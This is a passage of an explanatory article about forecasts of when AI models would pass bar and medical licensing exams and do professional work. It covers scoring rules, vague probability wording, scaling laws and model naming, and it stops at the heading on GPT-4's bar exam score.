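# Forecasts of when AI models would pass professional exams, see patients first and work as junior professionals

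## Model generations, professional thresholds and how forecasts are scored

Since about 2020, researchers, company executives and amateur forecasters have tried to predict when artificial intelligence would be able to do what professionals do. Some named the year in which AI would pass the bar exam or the medical licensing exam, or the model that would do it. Others predicted that AI would talk to patients before a doctor does, or do the work of a junior lawyer or a research intern. Many of these forecasts can now be checked. Judging them requires a few terms and a little arithmetic, and the result depends heavily on what the forecaster meant by "pass" or "the work".

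Most of the forecasts concern large language models. A large language model is a program that learns from a very large amount of text to predict the next word or fragment of a word. It answers a question by repeating that prediction, adding one fragment at a time, and its developers train it further to make its replies useful. They release these models in numbered families, of which OpenAI's GPT is the best known. A major numbered release, such as GPT-3, GPT-4 or GPT-5, is a model generation. Forecasters treat generations as steps on a scale of ability, partly because each of the early generations took far more computing power than the one before. Some models fall between generations. *GPT Takes the Bar Exam* (Bommarito and Katz, 2022), for example, tested text-davinci-003, one of several descendants of GPT-3 that many people, including OpenAI, had begun to call GPT-3.5.

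### Exam, task and role

An exam threshold is the score at which a human candidate would pass a named professional test. The claim that AI will match doctors could mean that a model will reach this threshold on the medical licensing exam, by answering questions without seeing any patients.

The same claim could describe a model that takes a patient's history, the interview about symptoms, past illnesses and medicines that usually comes before a physical examination. Suppose the patient has consented, a doctor follows the conversation and can interrupt, and the model's histories are as good as those of family doctors. The model has then reached a task threshold, because it does one bounded piece of professional work as well as a stated human comparison group. Matching third-year medical students is a different achievement from matching specialists, and a headline can easily obscure the difference.

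The claim could also describe a clinic where the AI is the only clinician the patient meets. There the model has crossed a role threshold, because an institution has given it the work of a position that would otherwise go to a person. If a person was going to do the job anyway, the model has only performed a task. In a trial of history-taking, for example, a doctor still sees the patient, and the clinic employs as many people as before. Supervision alone does not separate a role from a task, since young doctors work under supervision too. Most US medical boards give residents a permit to practise only within their training programme, according to the Federation of State Medical Boards' guide *About Physician Licensure*.

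A model need not pass the exam before it crosses the other thresholds. Whether it crosses a role threshold depends on a decision by an employer, a regulator or an insurer. They may give work to a model that does it worse than a person but far more cheaply, or withhold work from a model that does it better. Evidence about ability can therefore settle a forecast about an exam or a task, but only part of a forecast about a role.

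### What the exams test and what a licence adds

Professional exams come in a few formats, and some make a model's result easier to check than others. Multiple choice is the easiest. In a sample bar exam question that Bommarito and Katz reprint, a train has hit a man's car at a crossing, and a neighbour who did not see the accident is ready to testify that the train always sounds its whistle there. The candidate must decide whether the court may hear the testimony. Each of the four options pairs a yes or a no with a legal reason, and only one option gets both right. Guessing yields 25% on average. Anyone with the answer key can mark the paper in minutes, which helps explain why so many claims about AI and exams begin with multiple choice.

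In an essay question, the candidate analyses a set of facts in prose, and a grader has to judge the answer. A practical exercise imitates real work, such as writing a memo from a file of documents. The US bar exam has long combined multiple choice with both. Its successor, the NextGen UBE, which candidates could first sit in July 2026, consists of standalone multiple-choice questions, sets of questions about a shared scenario, and practical exercises called performance tasks, with no separate essay section. The *NextGen UBE Blueprint* (2025), published by NCBE, which writes the exam, allows 1.8 minutes for a standalone multiple-choice question and 60 minutes for a performance task. Above the Law (2025), a legal news site, describes the performance task as something a beginning lawyer should be able to do. It reports that performance tasks count for 30% of the score, question sets for 21%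 and standalone multiple-choice questions for 49%, so a model that answered only the standalone questions, all correctly, would get just under half the marks.

Medical licensing relies more on multiple-choice questions. The United States Medical Licensing Examination (USMLE) has three parts, called Steps, which candidates take over several years. USMLE's *Test Delivery Software Updates for Step 2 CK and Step 1* (2026) lists 280 multiple-choice questions in Step 1 and 316 in the Step 2 clinical knowledge exam. According to USMLE (2026), Step 3 has another 412 over two days, along with 13 or 14 computer simulations in which the candidate manages a case for at most 10 or 20 minutes.

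Medical students once also took an observed exam, Step 2 Clinical Skills, in which they met standardized patients, actors who present the same illness in the same way to every candidate. The American Medical Association's interview *USMLE Step 2 CS eliminated* explains that this let examiners assess how a student communicated, built rapport and reasoned towards a diagnosis. The exam's sponsors suspended it in May 2020 because of COVID-19. In January 2021 they dropped plans to bring it back, as USMLE (2021) announced, and said that the Step 3 simulations and some communication questions in Step 1 partly covered the same skills but were "not a replacement". Any report since then that a model passed the USMLE therefore refers to an exam with no live patients, real or acted.

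Passing an exam is only one of the requirements for becoming a doctor or a lawyer. State medical boards also require a medical degree and at least one year of postgraduate training (two or three in some states), and they review an applicant's mental, moral and physical fitness, often with a criminal background check. In law, Bommarito and Katz write, candidates usually need at least seven years of higher education, including three at an accredited law school, before they can sit the exam. Exam designers can leave a great deal untested because candidates must also complete years of study and, in medicine, hospital training. A model that passes has not met these other requirements, so its score does not mean the same thing as a human candidate's.

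### Resolution criteria and the Brier score

A resolution criterion is a rule, fixed in advance, for deciding whether a forecast came true, so that it can be scored. The forecast "A model will pass the bar exam by the end of 2024" leaves open whether the multiple-choice part is enough, which state's pass mark applies, who marks the essays and how many attempts the model gets. Bommarito and Katz ran GPT-3.5 through 107 practice exams with different instructions and settings, and their headline figure comes from the combination that worked best. This is a sensible way to find out what a model can do, but human candidates don't take the bar exam this way.

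Forecasting sites have rules for the gap between an event and its reporting. Good Judgment Open, where the public forecasts world events, counts an event from the day it happened, not the day the press reported it, according to its *Frequently Asked Questions (FAQ)* page. For AI exams the gap can be wide, since a company may know its model's score months before publishing it. The site also makes the final decision on unclear outcomes and may void a question.

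Once the outcome is known, the usual measure is the Brier score: the squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome, where the outcome counts as 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. Lower is better. A forecaster who gave a 60% chance of a pass that then happened scores (0.6 − 1)² = 0.16. One who gave 90% scores (0.9 − 1)² = 0.01. Confidence costs more when it is wrong:

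| Stated chance of a pass | Score if the model passes | Score if it fails |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| 60% | 0.16 | 0.36 |
| 90% | 0.01 | 0.81 |

Good Judgment Open adds the squared errors for "yes" and "no", so its scores for a yes/no question run from 0 to 2 and are double these figures. Anyone comparing scores from different sources has to check which version each one uses.

The Brier score squares the difference between forecast and outcome so that forecasters do best, on average, by stating the probability they believe. Statisticians call a rule with this property "proper". The *Scores FAQ* of Metaculus, another forecasting site, considers a simpler rule that is not proper, under which a forecaster's score is the probability they gave to whatever happened, and higher is better. Suppose a forecaster believes a pass has a 60% chance and states a probability *p*. Under the simpler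 rule, their expected score is 0.6*p* + 0.4(1 − *p*), which is highest at *p* = 1, so they do best by claiming certainty. Under the Brier score, their expected penalty is 0.6(1 − *p*)² + 0.4*p*², which is lowest at *p* = 0.6, where it equals 0.24. Claiming certainty would raise it to 0.40.

A Brier score from a single forecast is weak evidence of the forecaster's skill. A 60% forecast that comes true might reflect good judgement or a lucky guess, and only an average over many questions can begin to distinguish the two. Most people who made well-known predictions about AI and the professions made only one or two.

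### Why "quite possible" has no score

Many of them also gave no probability to put into the formula, though some set a time limit. At the end of 2022, Bommarito and Katz wrote that it was "quite possible" a language model would pass the bar within the next 0 to 18 months. In October 2025, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, called it "plausible" that the company would have an "intern-level AI research assistant" by September 2026, as quoted in TechRadar's *OpenAI says it has built an 'automated research intern'*.

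People have tried since the early Cold War to establish what words like "possible" usually mean in forecasts. In 1951 a US intelligence estimate called a Soviet-bloc attack on Yugoslavia a "serious possibility". In *Words of Estimative Probability*, Sherman Kent recalls asking fellow members of the board that had approved the wording what odds they had in mind. Their answers ran from 20% to 80%. Kent concluded that "possible" should mean only that something is neither certain nor ruled out, and that writers must never attach an adverb or adjective to it, a rule that "quite possible" breaks.

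David Wark surveyed 240 intelligence analysts for *The Definition of Some Estimative Expressions* and found that they agreed more on the meaning of some probability words than others. For "probably", the most common answer was 75%, and 90% of the analysts chose odds within ten points of it. For "possibly", the most common answer was 50%, and only 53% of the analysts chose odds within ten points of it. *How Unlikely Is "Unlikely"?* (Petridis, Pelechrinis and Obradovic, 2026) describes earlier studies in which people's readings of "possible" clustered near 0% and near 50%. Presumably some people take the word to mean "it can't be ruled out" and others take it to mean "it could go either way".

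Adding "quite" doesn't make a phrase easier to convert into a number, either. Duan, Liu and colleagues (2026) pooled human ratings of 115 probability phrases in *"very likely" Means "uncertain"?*. "Quite likely" averages 72% against 66% for "likely", but "quite probable" averages 60% against 68% for "probable". The ratings come from different studies, so the reversal may be due to differences in who answered, but it gives little reason to assign a number to "quite possible". Their table has no entry for that phrase or for "plausible".

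The score would depend on the number chosen to represent "possible". According to *Anthropomimetic Uncertainty* (2025), a paper on how people and language models express doubt, people use and understand the word for probabilities from 17% to 89%. If the event happens, a reading of 89% gives a Brier score of 0.01 and a reading of 17% gives 0.69. If it does not happen, the scores are 0.79 and 0.03. Whatever the outcome, readers can make the forecast look excellent or foolish by choosing a number that suits their view of it.

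Altman's sentence also does not define "intern-level", and adding a probability would not have fixed that. TechRadar reports OpenAI's explanation of "research intern" in its coverage of the company's announcement that it had built one. A definition given alongside the result, by the company whose forecast is being judged, is a poor substitute for a resolution criterion set in advance.

### Dates, generations and scores

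A forecast by date sets a deadline, such as predicting that a model will pass the exam before 1 January 2025. This is useful because the deadline will arrive whatever AI companies do. But the forecast combines a guess about how capable the next models will be with a guess about how soon companies will build and release them, and a forecaster can be right about one and wrong about the other.

A forecast by model generation names a model instead of a date, such as "GPT-5 will pass." This separates the guess about ability from the guess about timing, and it suits people who reason from the computing power that goes into each generation. Its weakness is that the company chooses the model names. The models that Petridis and colleagues tested include GPT-5, GPT-5.1, GPT-5.2, GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.5, as well as "mini" and "nano" versions of GPT-5.4. A forecast about "GPT-5" doesn't specify which of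 these count. If the company abandons the numbering, the forecast may never resolve.

The third kind of forecast predicts a score on a fixed day, such as the best published result on a named test as of 30 June 2025. Because the answer is a number, a forecaster can be nearly right. The ordinary Brier score does not reward near misses, so Good Judgment Open uses a modified rule that gives credit for them when a question divides the possible results into ordered ranges. This kind of forecast suits exams well, and it suits a task if researchers have agreed on how to measure it. It hardly suits a role, because a hospital either gives the work to a model or does not.

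Forecasters often mix predictions about dates with predictions about model generations without saying so. Bommarito and Katz gave a deadline in months but based it on "anecdotal evidence" about GPT-4, which OpenAI had not yet released, and about another family of models. If GPT-4 had come out two years late, their forecast could have missed its deadline even if they were right about what GPT-4 could do.

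## Forecasts of what GPT-4, GPT-5 and later models would be able to do

No published forecast seems to predict that one model generation would pass a professional exam, the next would handle a patient's first encounter and a later one would do a junior intern's work. The closest match is organized by year instead of by model. A contributor to the online forum LessWrong wrote down guesses for 2022 to 2026 in half an hour, mostly for fun. The contributor guessed that models would be accurate enough to pass the multistate bar exam, the multiple-choice part of the US bar, in 2023, that chatbots would diagnose better than nearly all doctors in 2024, and that contract drafting would be mostly automatable in 2025. The first guess came true with GPT-4. For the second, the contributor didn't specify which patients or doctors, and diagnosis is only part of a first encounter. Whether the third was right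 depends on what "mostly" means.

People who did name a generation usually predicted something much smaller than a profession, or something much vaguer.

### What GPT-4 would fail at

While GPT-3 was still OpenAI's latest model, LessWrong users debated *What will GPT-4 be incapable of?* One predicted that GPT-4 would correctly answer at most half of the end-of-chapter questions in a school science textbook after reading the rest of the book. The same user guessed 1% for questions that require combining ideas. Another offered to bet a dollar that GPT-7 would do the multiplication in a tax return with 90% accuracy.

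Someone then pointed out that it is hard to bet on a product that doesn't exist. The reply defined "GPT-4" as a model released on OpenAI's site before the end of 2022, with "GPT" in its name and at least ten times as many parameters (the numbers a model adjusts as it learns) as GPT-3. OpenAI released GPT-4 on 14 March 2023, ten weeks too late, and did not publish its parameter count, so strictly none of the thread's predictions can be resolved. The textbook forecast still seems wrong, though. The *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) describes human-level performance on most of the academic and professional exams OpenAI tried, with no training aimed at those exams.

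In a later thread, users tried to name the least impressive thing GPT-4 would be unable to do. One user gave a more robust definition of GPT-4 as whatever OpenAI called GPT-4, or any clear successor to GPT-3 regardless of size, if it appeared within two years. Most answers were puzzles, such as reversing a string of letters or counting how often a particular word appears in a sentence. A few were closer to work tasks. One user gave an 80% chance that GPT-4 would be worse than a knowledgeable person at helping someone install a reversing camera in a car. This forecast compared the model with a human on a specific task, but nobody said how to choose the human.

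Another user was 95% sure that GPT-4 would be unable to contribute to "the core cognitive tasks involved in AI programming". Programmers soon used GPT-4 to write and debug machine-learning code. On a scale from 0 to 1, the forecast's Brier score is 0.90 if that counts as a core task and 0.0025 if it doesn't.

Late in 2022 the blogger nostalgebraist, in *gpt-4 prediction*, declined to forecast what GPT-4 would be able to do. No GPT model could yet read Morse code, so it seemed safe to predict that GPT-4 couldn't either, but nostalgebraist concluded that the result would prove nothing about the model or the forecaster. The post instead predicted that GPT-4 "won't be very useful". For at least a year after its release, businesses would use it for roughly the same work as GPT-3, in roughly the same amounts. A product that "performs all the tasks we expect of a typical junior SDE" (software engineer)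 would count against this prediction. The argument rested more on users not knowing what such a machine was for than on the model's ability. Nostalgebraist compared OpenAI to a company selling nuclear reactors with thousands of mysterious knobs.

The post ends by testing its prediction against OpenAI's expectation that revenue would grow dramatically in 2023 and 2024. Nostalgebraist wrote that one or the other would come true, but almost certainly not both. Revenue did take off, so the prediction failed. Yet GPT-4 did not take over a junior engineer's whole job in that year. The forecaster Peter Wildeford, in *GPT-5*, describes GPT-4 as "a useful copilot". Nostalgebraist was right that models were some way from filling a whole role, but wrong to think that usage would stay small until they could, because plenty of people will pay for a tool that does part of a job.

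In *Retrospective on GPT-4 predictions after the release of GPT-4*, McAleese (2023) checked forecasts published a month before the release. McAleese had expected a text-only model, but GPT-4 also accepted images. On MMLU, a multiple-choice test in 57 subjects that include law and medicine, McAleese had forecast a record score of 79.4%, and GPT-4 set a record of 86.4%. McAleese called this forecast fairly accurate because the error was 8.1% of the true score. A reader disagreed, because McAleese had expected GPT-4 to get 20.6% of the questions wrong, about one and a half times the actual 13.6%. The reader's measure is more useful for professional work, because mistakes harm clients and patients.

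### AI researchers, remote workers and GPT-5

In 2023, soon after GPT-4 came out, a LessWrong commenter wrote that GPT-5 should reach the skill level of an AI researcher and that GPT-6 should be better than almost every AI researcher. When another user offered to bet against the forecast, the commenter said it was about versions with extra training and practice at designing AI, so the bet would not resolve if nobody built them.

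OpenAI released GPT-5 in August 2025. A year later, OpenAI judged in its *GPT-5.6 August Update* that neither of the newer models GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-5.6 Luna reached its "High" threshold for AI self-improvement. It would be odd to call GPT-5 an AI researcher if its successors fell short of that threshold, although the commenter's forecast was conditional and so may not count as wrong. The claim about GPT-6 also goes well beyond the research "intern" that OpenAI says it has built.

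Sceptics also made forecasts about specific generations of models. In *What to expect when you're expecting*, Gary Marcus predicted that GPT-5 by itself would not be an artificial general intelligence (AGI), a system able to take on arbitrary tasks, and would not drive a car reliably. He also expected people who build assistants and agents to find that it could not "reliably enough" match what users said to what they wanted, a prediction that can't be tested without a number for "reliably enough". The AGI prediction held up, by most accounts, but such judgments can have little basis. Second Thoughts' *35 Thoughts About AGI and 1 About GPT-5* expresses certainty that current AIs aren't AGI while admitting to not knowing what is missing.

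At least one well-known forecast about GPT-5 may rest on a misreported answer. Notes from a question session with Sam Altman recorded that GPT-5 "might be able to pass the Turing test", in which a machine tries to pass for a person in conversation. McCarthy, in *All of Sean McCarthy's Comments + Replies*, objected that the notes misrepresented the answer. By his account, Altman was asked how far away such a machine was and said it was technically feasible in the near term, but that the effort was better spent elsewhere.

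The most influential series of forecasts came from Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, who compared generations of models to people at different ages. *Summary of Situational Awareness*, a digest of his essay, describes GPT-2 as roughly a preschooler, able to put together basic sentences occasionally. GPT-3 was an elementary schooler who could do simple tasks with clear instructions, and GPT-4 was a smart high schooler who could write complicated code and long, coherent essays. In *Situational Awareness*, Aschenbrenner (2024) argued that another jump of the same size could produce models "as smart as PhDs or experts that can work beside us as coworkers". They would look less like a tool and more like a "drop-in remote worker". He called AGI by 2027 "strikingly plausible", which isn't a numerical probability and so can't be given a Brier score.

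Aschenbrenner's lower steps, such as a high schooler, are levels of ability, but his top step, a remote worker, is a role.

| Forecast | Verdict |
|---|---|
| GPT-4 won't answer half the questions in a school science textbook | Wrong |
| GPT-4 won't contribute to the core tasks of AI programming | Undecidable |
| GPT-4 will set a record on MMLU | Right |
| GPT-4 will accept only text | Wrong |
| Businesses will use GPT-4 about as much as they used GPT-3, for at least a year | Wrong |
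| GPT-5 will have the skill of an AI researcher | Wrong, unless the extra-training condition voids it |
| GPT-5 by itself won't be AGI | Right, on most definitions |
| Models will work as drop-in remote workers by 2027 | Undecidable until the date passes |

### From computing power to test scores to jobs

The more careful of these forecasts rely on a three-step argument: more computing power (compute) in training lowers a model's prediction error, lower error goes with higher test scores, and higher scores suggest that the model can do the work of more senior people.

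The error in question is the loss. Before each word or fragment of text (a token), the model gives a probability to every possible continuation. Its loss is the average of −ln *p*, where *p* is the probability it gave to the token that actually came next. Hoffmann and colleagues, in a 2022 paper known by the name of its model, Chinchilla, fitted a formula to many training runs:

loss = 1.69 + 406.4/*N*^0.34 + 410.7/*D*^0.28

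Here *N* is the number of parameters and *D* the number of training tokens. Training takes about 6*ND* arithmetic operations. GPT-3 had 175 billion parameters and OpenAI trained it on 300 billion tokens, which gives about 3.15 × 10²³ operations and a loss of 2.00. Multiplying both *N* and *D* by ten multiplies the compute by 100 and lowers the loss to 1.85. The loss cannot fall below 1.69, and the part above that falls by about half. The typical (geometric mean) probability the model assigns to the correct next token rises from 14% to 16%, which doesn't show whether it can pass the bar exam.

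The formula describes one way of training, and researchers keep finding better ones. The Chinchilla paper replaced an earlier set of scaling laws that Jared Kaplan and colleagues had published in 2020. In the discussion under *PaLM in "Extrapolating GPT-N performance"*, a commenter compared the two sets by eye, and performance that took 10²⁷ operations under the old laws seemed to take only 10²⁵ under the new ones. If that is right, the change of method cut the compute needed by a factor of 100. Outsiders also have to guess how much compute a company will use. McAleese's guess for GPT-4 was about a quarter of the later estimate of 2.2 × 10²⁵ operations, which probably explains part of the miss on MMLU.

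In *Extrapolating GPT-N performance*, Lukas Finnveden estimated test scores from loss, using results OpenAI published for eight models of different sizes, the largest of them GPT-3. He sorted the tests into 11 categories, such as translation, reading comprehension and arithmetic, and rescaled the scores so that random guessing counted as 0 and the maximum as 1. On a four-option test, 70% correct becomes (70 − 25)/(100 − 25) = 0.6. He plotted these scores against each model's loss, fitted straight lines and S-shaped curves, and used the scaling laws to estimate how much compute would bring the loss low enough for a given score. He thought the straight lines would probably be too optimistic above 90%, and that the S-curves were more likely to underestimate progress than overestimate it.

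Most categories improved at similar rates, but scores on arithmetic and unscrambling letters stayed flat across the smaller models and then rose sharply. When Finnveden checked his curves again in 2023, OpenAI had published GPT-4's results on only four of the more than 20 tests. GPT-4's average on those four was right on trend. It was ahead of the curve on grade-school science and behind it on reading comprehension and on working out what a pronoun refers to.

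Larger collections of results show a similar pattern. *How predictable is language model benchmark performance?* (2023), by the research institute Epoch AI, examined 36 model sizes across a 100,000-fold range of compute. Overall scores on MMLU and on BIG-Bench, a large collection of varied tasks, followed a fairly smooth S-curve. Nostalgebraist used BIG-Bench to argue the opposite. Both can be right, because averages over many tasks change smoothly, while performance on a single task may improve steadily, suddenly or not at all. A small change in the wording of a question can also determine whether a model appears able to do it. OpenAI's models, for example, had done worse on a task called hindsight neglect as they grew, until GPT-4 reversed the trend.

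This is a particular problem for exam forecasts, because a professional exam is one test with one pass mark. McAleese's forecast was seven points too low, which matters little when forecasting a score. But if a pass mark had fallen between 79.4% and 86.4%, the same error would have meant predicting a fail for a model that passed.

Predicting how well a model would do a job from its test scores is even harder. Finnveden expected that a model with near-perfect scores could quite easily be adapted to many specific tasks in customer service, personal assistance and research assistance, such as finding citations or errors in code. But he guessed that it would be much worse than people at a lot of important work. He wrote that no score on these tests would be much direct evidence that a model could make long-term plans or come up with new scientific ideas.

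A language-technology researcher who replied to Finnveden gave the example of journalism. People were testing whether readers could tell GPT-3's articles from human ones, but a reporter's job is to decide what is news, find sources, judge whom to trust and answer for the result. Finnveden replied that people have automated a great deal with machines that cannot be held accountable, and that error rates of 0.1% to 1% would be acceptable for many tasks, including his own examples. Both points seem fair, but how much each applies depends on the occupation, and in medicine and law someone must answer for the result.

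Comparisons with schoolchildren hide this gap. Lawfare, a site on law and national security, calls the claim that GPT-4 is as smart as a bright high schooler a "leap of faith". Teenagers who do well in exams tend to have other abilities too, such as remembering yesterday's lesson and planning a week's work, but a model that does well may lack them. Another reader of Aschenbrenner's essay found the comparison reasonable by some measures, but thought it might overstate GPT-4's ability to plan long-term by five orders of magnitude (a factor of 100,000).

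### How long is a generation?

Forecasters have often treated each new model generation as a 100-fold increase in compute. In a comment reproduced on McCarthy's page, for example, "GPT-5" means a model about two orders of magnitude beyond its predecessor. If compute grows by a factor of *g* each year, such a generation takes log 100 / log *g* years, or about 3.3 years at fourfold growth.

As compute grows, developers also find ways to reach the same score with less of it, and forecasters multiply the two effects to get "effective compute". *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho and colleagues, December 2025) estimated that efficiency improves about sixfold a year. Combined with fourfold annual growth in compute, that makes effective compute grow 24-fold a year, and a generation takes only 1.4 years. Aschenbrenner assumed that compute and efficiency would each grow by half an order of magnitude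 (about 3.2 times) a year.

| What the forecaster counts | Growth per year | Years to reach 100 times |
|---|---|---|
| Compute, at Aschenbrenner's rate | 3.2 times | 4.0 |
| Compute, at fourfold growth | 4 times | 3.3 |
| Efficiency alone, at Ho and colleagues' rate | 6 times | 2.6 |
| Both, at Aschenbrenner's rates | 10 times | 2.0 |
| Both, at fourfold and sixfold growth | 24 times | 1.4 |

Fourfold annual growth fits the early record. By the figures above, GPT-4 used about 70 times as much compute as GPT-3 and came out a little under three years later, so compute grew slightly more than fourfold a year. Even this generation's increase was less than 100 times. Increases in effective compute have been larger. The abstract of Aschenbrenner's *From GPT-4 to AGI* (2024) puts the two steps from GPT-2 to GPT-4 at 4.5 to 6 orders of magnitude in total, or roughly 180 to 1,000 times per step.

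*Aschenbrenner's Receipts* (Dubach, 2026) puts the scale-up that Aschenbrenner projected from GPT-4 to 2027 at roughly five orders of magnitude. At his own rate of one order of magnitude a year, counting from GPT-4's release, even the smaller jump of 4.5 would not be complete until September 2027. At 24-fold annual growth, it would have been complete by about June 2026. So people who disagree only about the growth rates of compute and efficiency could differ by more than a year on when to check the forecast.

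More recent evidence casts doubt on fourfold growth as a guide to individual models. Jared Kaplan, the lead author of the 2020 scaling laws and now Anthropic's chief science officer, wrote in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (December 2026) that Anthropic trained most of the Claude models it released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, with fewer than 10²⁶ operations. That is less than five times the estimate for GPT-4, whereas fourfold growth since GPT-4's release would have meant well over 100 times. If a generation means 100 times the compute, these models are at most a third of a generation past GPT-4, though they can do far more.

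Kaplan attributes most of the growth in capabilities in recent years to algorithmic progress, although he still calls compute "perhaps the most important resource" for AI research. He also says that public estimates of Claude's training compute have typically been too high. If outsiders have also overestimated other companies' compute, they may have underestimated how fast efficiency improves, because the models needed less compute to reach their scores. The sixfold figure could then be too low. But multiplying it by a growth rate for compute that no longer holds would overestimate progress.

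### Which model counts as GPT-5?

For a few years, GPT version numbers roughly followed compute. If a whole number stands for a 100-fold increase in compute, half a number stands for a 10-fold increase, so the name GPT-4.5 suggests a model halfway to the next generation. *A Bear Case*, a sceptical forecast from 2025, lists GPT-4.5 among the recent models that had turned out largely as its author expected.

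By then OpenAI had started a second series. In September 2024 it introduced o1, a model that works through a problem at length before answering, and o3 followed. LifeArchitect's page *GPT-5* quotes Altman as saying the company had thought at one point, "maybe we'll call this GPT-5". It decided against the name because o1 was a different way of using a model and was good at different things.

The model released as GPT-5 in August 2025 was partly a merger of the two series. Users had previously chosen between a quick answer and a reasoning model such as o3. Second Thoughts explains that GPT-5 automatically selected how long to reason about each question, and by many reports it often selected wrongly. Wildeford thought the release was a small step in intelligence and that OpenAI had built it for everyday users because that was where the money was. A reader of Redwood Research's *My AGI timeline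 updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)* (2025) suggested that OpenAI had wanted to match its competitors with the smallest model possible.

OpenAI's model names multiplied afterwards. Gwern's *'GPT-5' directory* includes GPT-5.3-Codex, a version for programming. By August 2026 OpenAI had two sets of GPT-5.6 models in use, distinguished by month. The July versions stayed in its Codex and Work products, while the August versions were released elsewhere. According to LifeArchitect's *GPT-6* page, GPT-6 Astra followed on 3 September 2026, 13 months after GPT-5. The gap between GPT-3 and GPT-4 had been almost three years, which one LessWrong user took as a sign that progress was slowing, since GPT-3 had come only a year after GPT-2. The same reasoning would suggest that progress sped up sharply in 2026, but the dates only show when OpenAI chose to use the next number.

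The resolution date of the 2023 forecast about GPT-5 and AI researchers depended on how OpenAI named its models. If OpenAI had followed Altman's first idea and called o1 GPT-5, the forecast would have resolved in September 2024. Under the actual names, it came due in August 2025. Someone who counts every model numbered 5.x could have waited for GPT-5.6, two years after o1.

### Why forecast by generation at all?

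Even so, a forecast about a model generation can hold up when the expected release date is wrong. The forecast in the first LessWrong thread failed as stated because someone had attached a deadline to "GPT-4", while the forecast about textbook questions still made sense ten weeks later. In early 2023, Metaculus forecasters gave a 50% chance that GPT-4 would be out by May, and McAleese expected it around the middle of the year. GPT-4 came out before both dates, but this did not affect McAleese's forecast of its MMLU score.

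Within one company's products, higher-numbered models have also usually been better. *Performance of Successive Generative Pre-trained Transformer (GPT) Models in Medical Cases* compared six OpenAI models, from GPT-3.5 Turbo to GPT-5, on 78 case descriptions in sleep medicine. Diagnostic accuracy rose with each generation, starting from 74.4%. It is therefore fairly safe to forecast that the next generation will do better than the last, but a forecast about a threshold also requires estimating how much better, which is difficult.

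Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, told the interviewer Dwarkesh Patel in 2026 that models had advanced roughly as he expected, give or take a year or two, from the level of a smart high school student to that of a smart college student, and then to beginning to do PhD-level and professional work. He said they had gone further in programming. His account supports Aschenbrenner's sequence as a rough description. But Amodei was looking back, he runs a company that sells these models, and "beginning to do" professional work could describe almost any level of performance on a particular job.

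Some forecasters have looked for a unit that doesn't depend on how companies name their models. *What will GPT-2030 look like?*, by Steinhardt, describes "GPT2030", an imaginary model with whatever abilities current rates of progress imply for 2030. Forecasters can still talk about a single model, and the year in its name sets the date for checking the forecast. Redwood Research judged progress in 2025 by the length of the software tasks that models could complete, measured by how long the tasks take people. On that measure, 2025 was on trend or somewhat above it, even though GPT-5 had disappointed many people. Redwood's author expects the measure to stop meaning much once models can do month-long tasks with 80% reliability, and doubts that anyone will have good tests for tasks of that length, which is shorter than many internships.

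## The bar exam forecast and GPT-4's disputed score

When Bommarito and Katz tested GPT-3.5 in December 2022, most US states used the Uniform Bar Exam (UBE), the predecessor of the NextGen exam. Candidates sat it for 12 hours over two days. Katz, Bommarito and colleagues (2024), in *GPT-4 passes the bar exam*, give its structure:

| Part | Questions | Time | Points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Multiple choice | 200 | 6 hours | 200 |
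| Essays | 6 | 3 hours | 120 |
| Performance test | 2 | 3 hours | 80 |

Examiners add up the points, and generally no part has its own minimum, so a strong multiple-choice score can make up for weak essays. The pass mark out of 400 ranges from 260 in Alabama and Minnesota to 273 in Arizona. New York requires 266, and 270 is enough in most states that use the exam. About one in five candidates fail on their first attempt.

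Examiners convert the number of correct multiple-choice answers to scaled points after each sitting, to keep scores comparable from one exam to the next. Bommarito and Katz estimate that a candidate who answers about 60% of the questions correctly gets roughly 133 points, half of New York's pass mark. They put the passing range at about 58% to 62%, assuming the candidate also does adequately on the written parts.

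### How to answer the train whistle question

In the sample question about the train whistle, the railroad wants to call the neighbour, who has lived near the crossing for 15 years but didn't see the accident. May the court hear her say that the train always sounds its whistle there? The options are:

- No, because she has no personal knowledge of the incident.
- No, because habit evidence covers only people, not businesses.
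- Yes, as evidence of a routine practice.
- Yes, as a summary of her present sense impressions.

The answer is routine practice. Rule 406 of the Federal Rules of Evidence lets a court hear about an organisation's routine as evidence that it did the same thing on a particular day, so the option about businesses is wrong. The option about personal knowledge is also wrong. Witnesses normally need personal knowledge, but the neighbour has it, because she is testifying about the routine she has heard for years and not about the accident. A present sense impression is a remark that someone makes during an event or immediately after it, and she made none about this one.

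A candidate who remembers only that courts accept evidence of routine can still rule out both "no" answers and guess between the other two. Partial knowledge like this was central to the argument that a model would soon pass.

### Why a failing score led to a forecast of a pass

GPT-3.5 answered 50.3% of a full practice exam correctly, while human candidates average 68%. It reached the passing range in two of the seven subjects, scoring 63% in evidence and 62% in torts, the law of civil wrongs such as negligence. It scored 35% in criminal law, half the human average.

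Bommarito and Katz had also asked the model to rank its three best answers to each question. The right answer was among its top two choices 71% of the time and among its top three 88% of the time, compared with 50% and 75% for guessing. They reasoned that if a model knew nothing about an area of law, its ranking would have little to do with which answer was correct. If the right answer often came second, the model probably knew the law but had been misled by wording that the examiners had made confusing on purpose. A later model would then only have to choose better between its top two answers.

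The 71% is less impressive than it sounds, because it includes all the questions that the model got right first time. GPT-3.5's first choice was wrong about half the time. In those cases its second choice was right about 42% of the time (21 percentage points out of 50), compared with 33% for a random choice among the three remaining answers. The equivalent figure was 58% in contracts, which fits the argument well, but 26% in torts, which is worse than chance. Each subject had only about 25 questions, so some of this variation is probably luck.

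The paper also based its forecast on how quickly models had improved on similar problems, and on anecdotal evidence about GPT-4 and Bloom, an openly available family of models. Its authors had worked on related tasks for two decades and had not expected GPT-3.5 to do so well. When they gave it extra training on 200 practice questions, it did worse. A pass would therefore probably have to come from a better general model, and they had heard that one was coming.

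Their deadline of 18 months ran until the middle of 2024. It is less clear whether they expected a model to pass the whole exam by then or only the multiple-choice part. The paper's abstract predicts a pass on the multiple-choice part, but the sentence before the one with the time limit says that a model may soon pass "the Bar". Molander's *Just the Beginning*, a news item from Katz's law school, gives the narrower version. In it, Katz recalled that others were more pessimistic at the time. They accepted that AI would eventually pass the multiple-choice part, but many said it was "never going be able to do the essays".

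### GPT-4's 297 points

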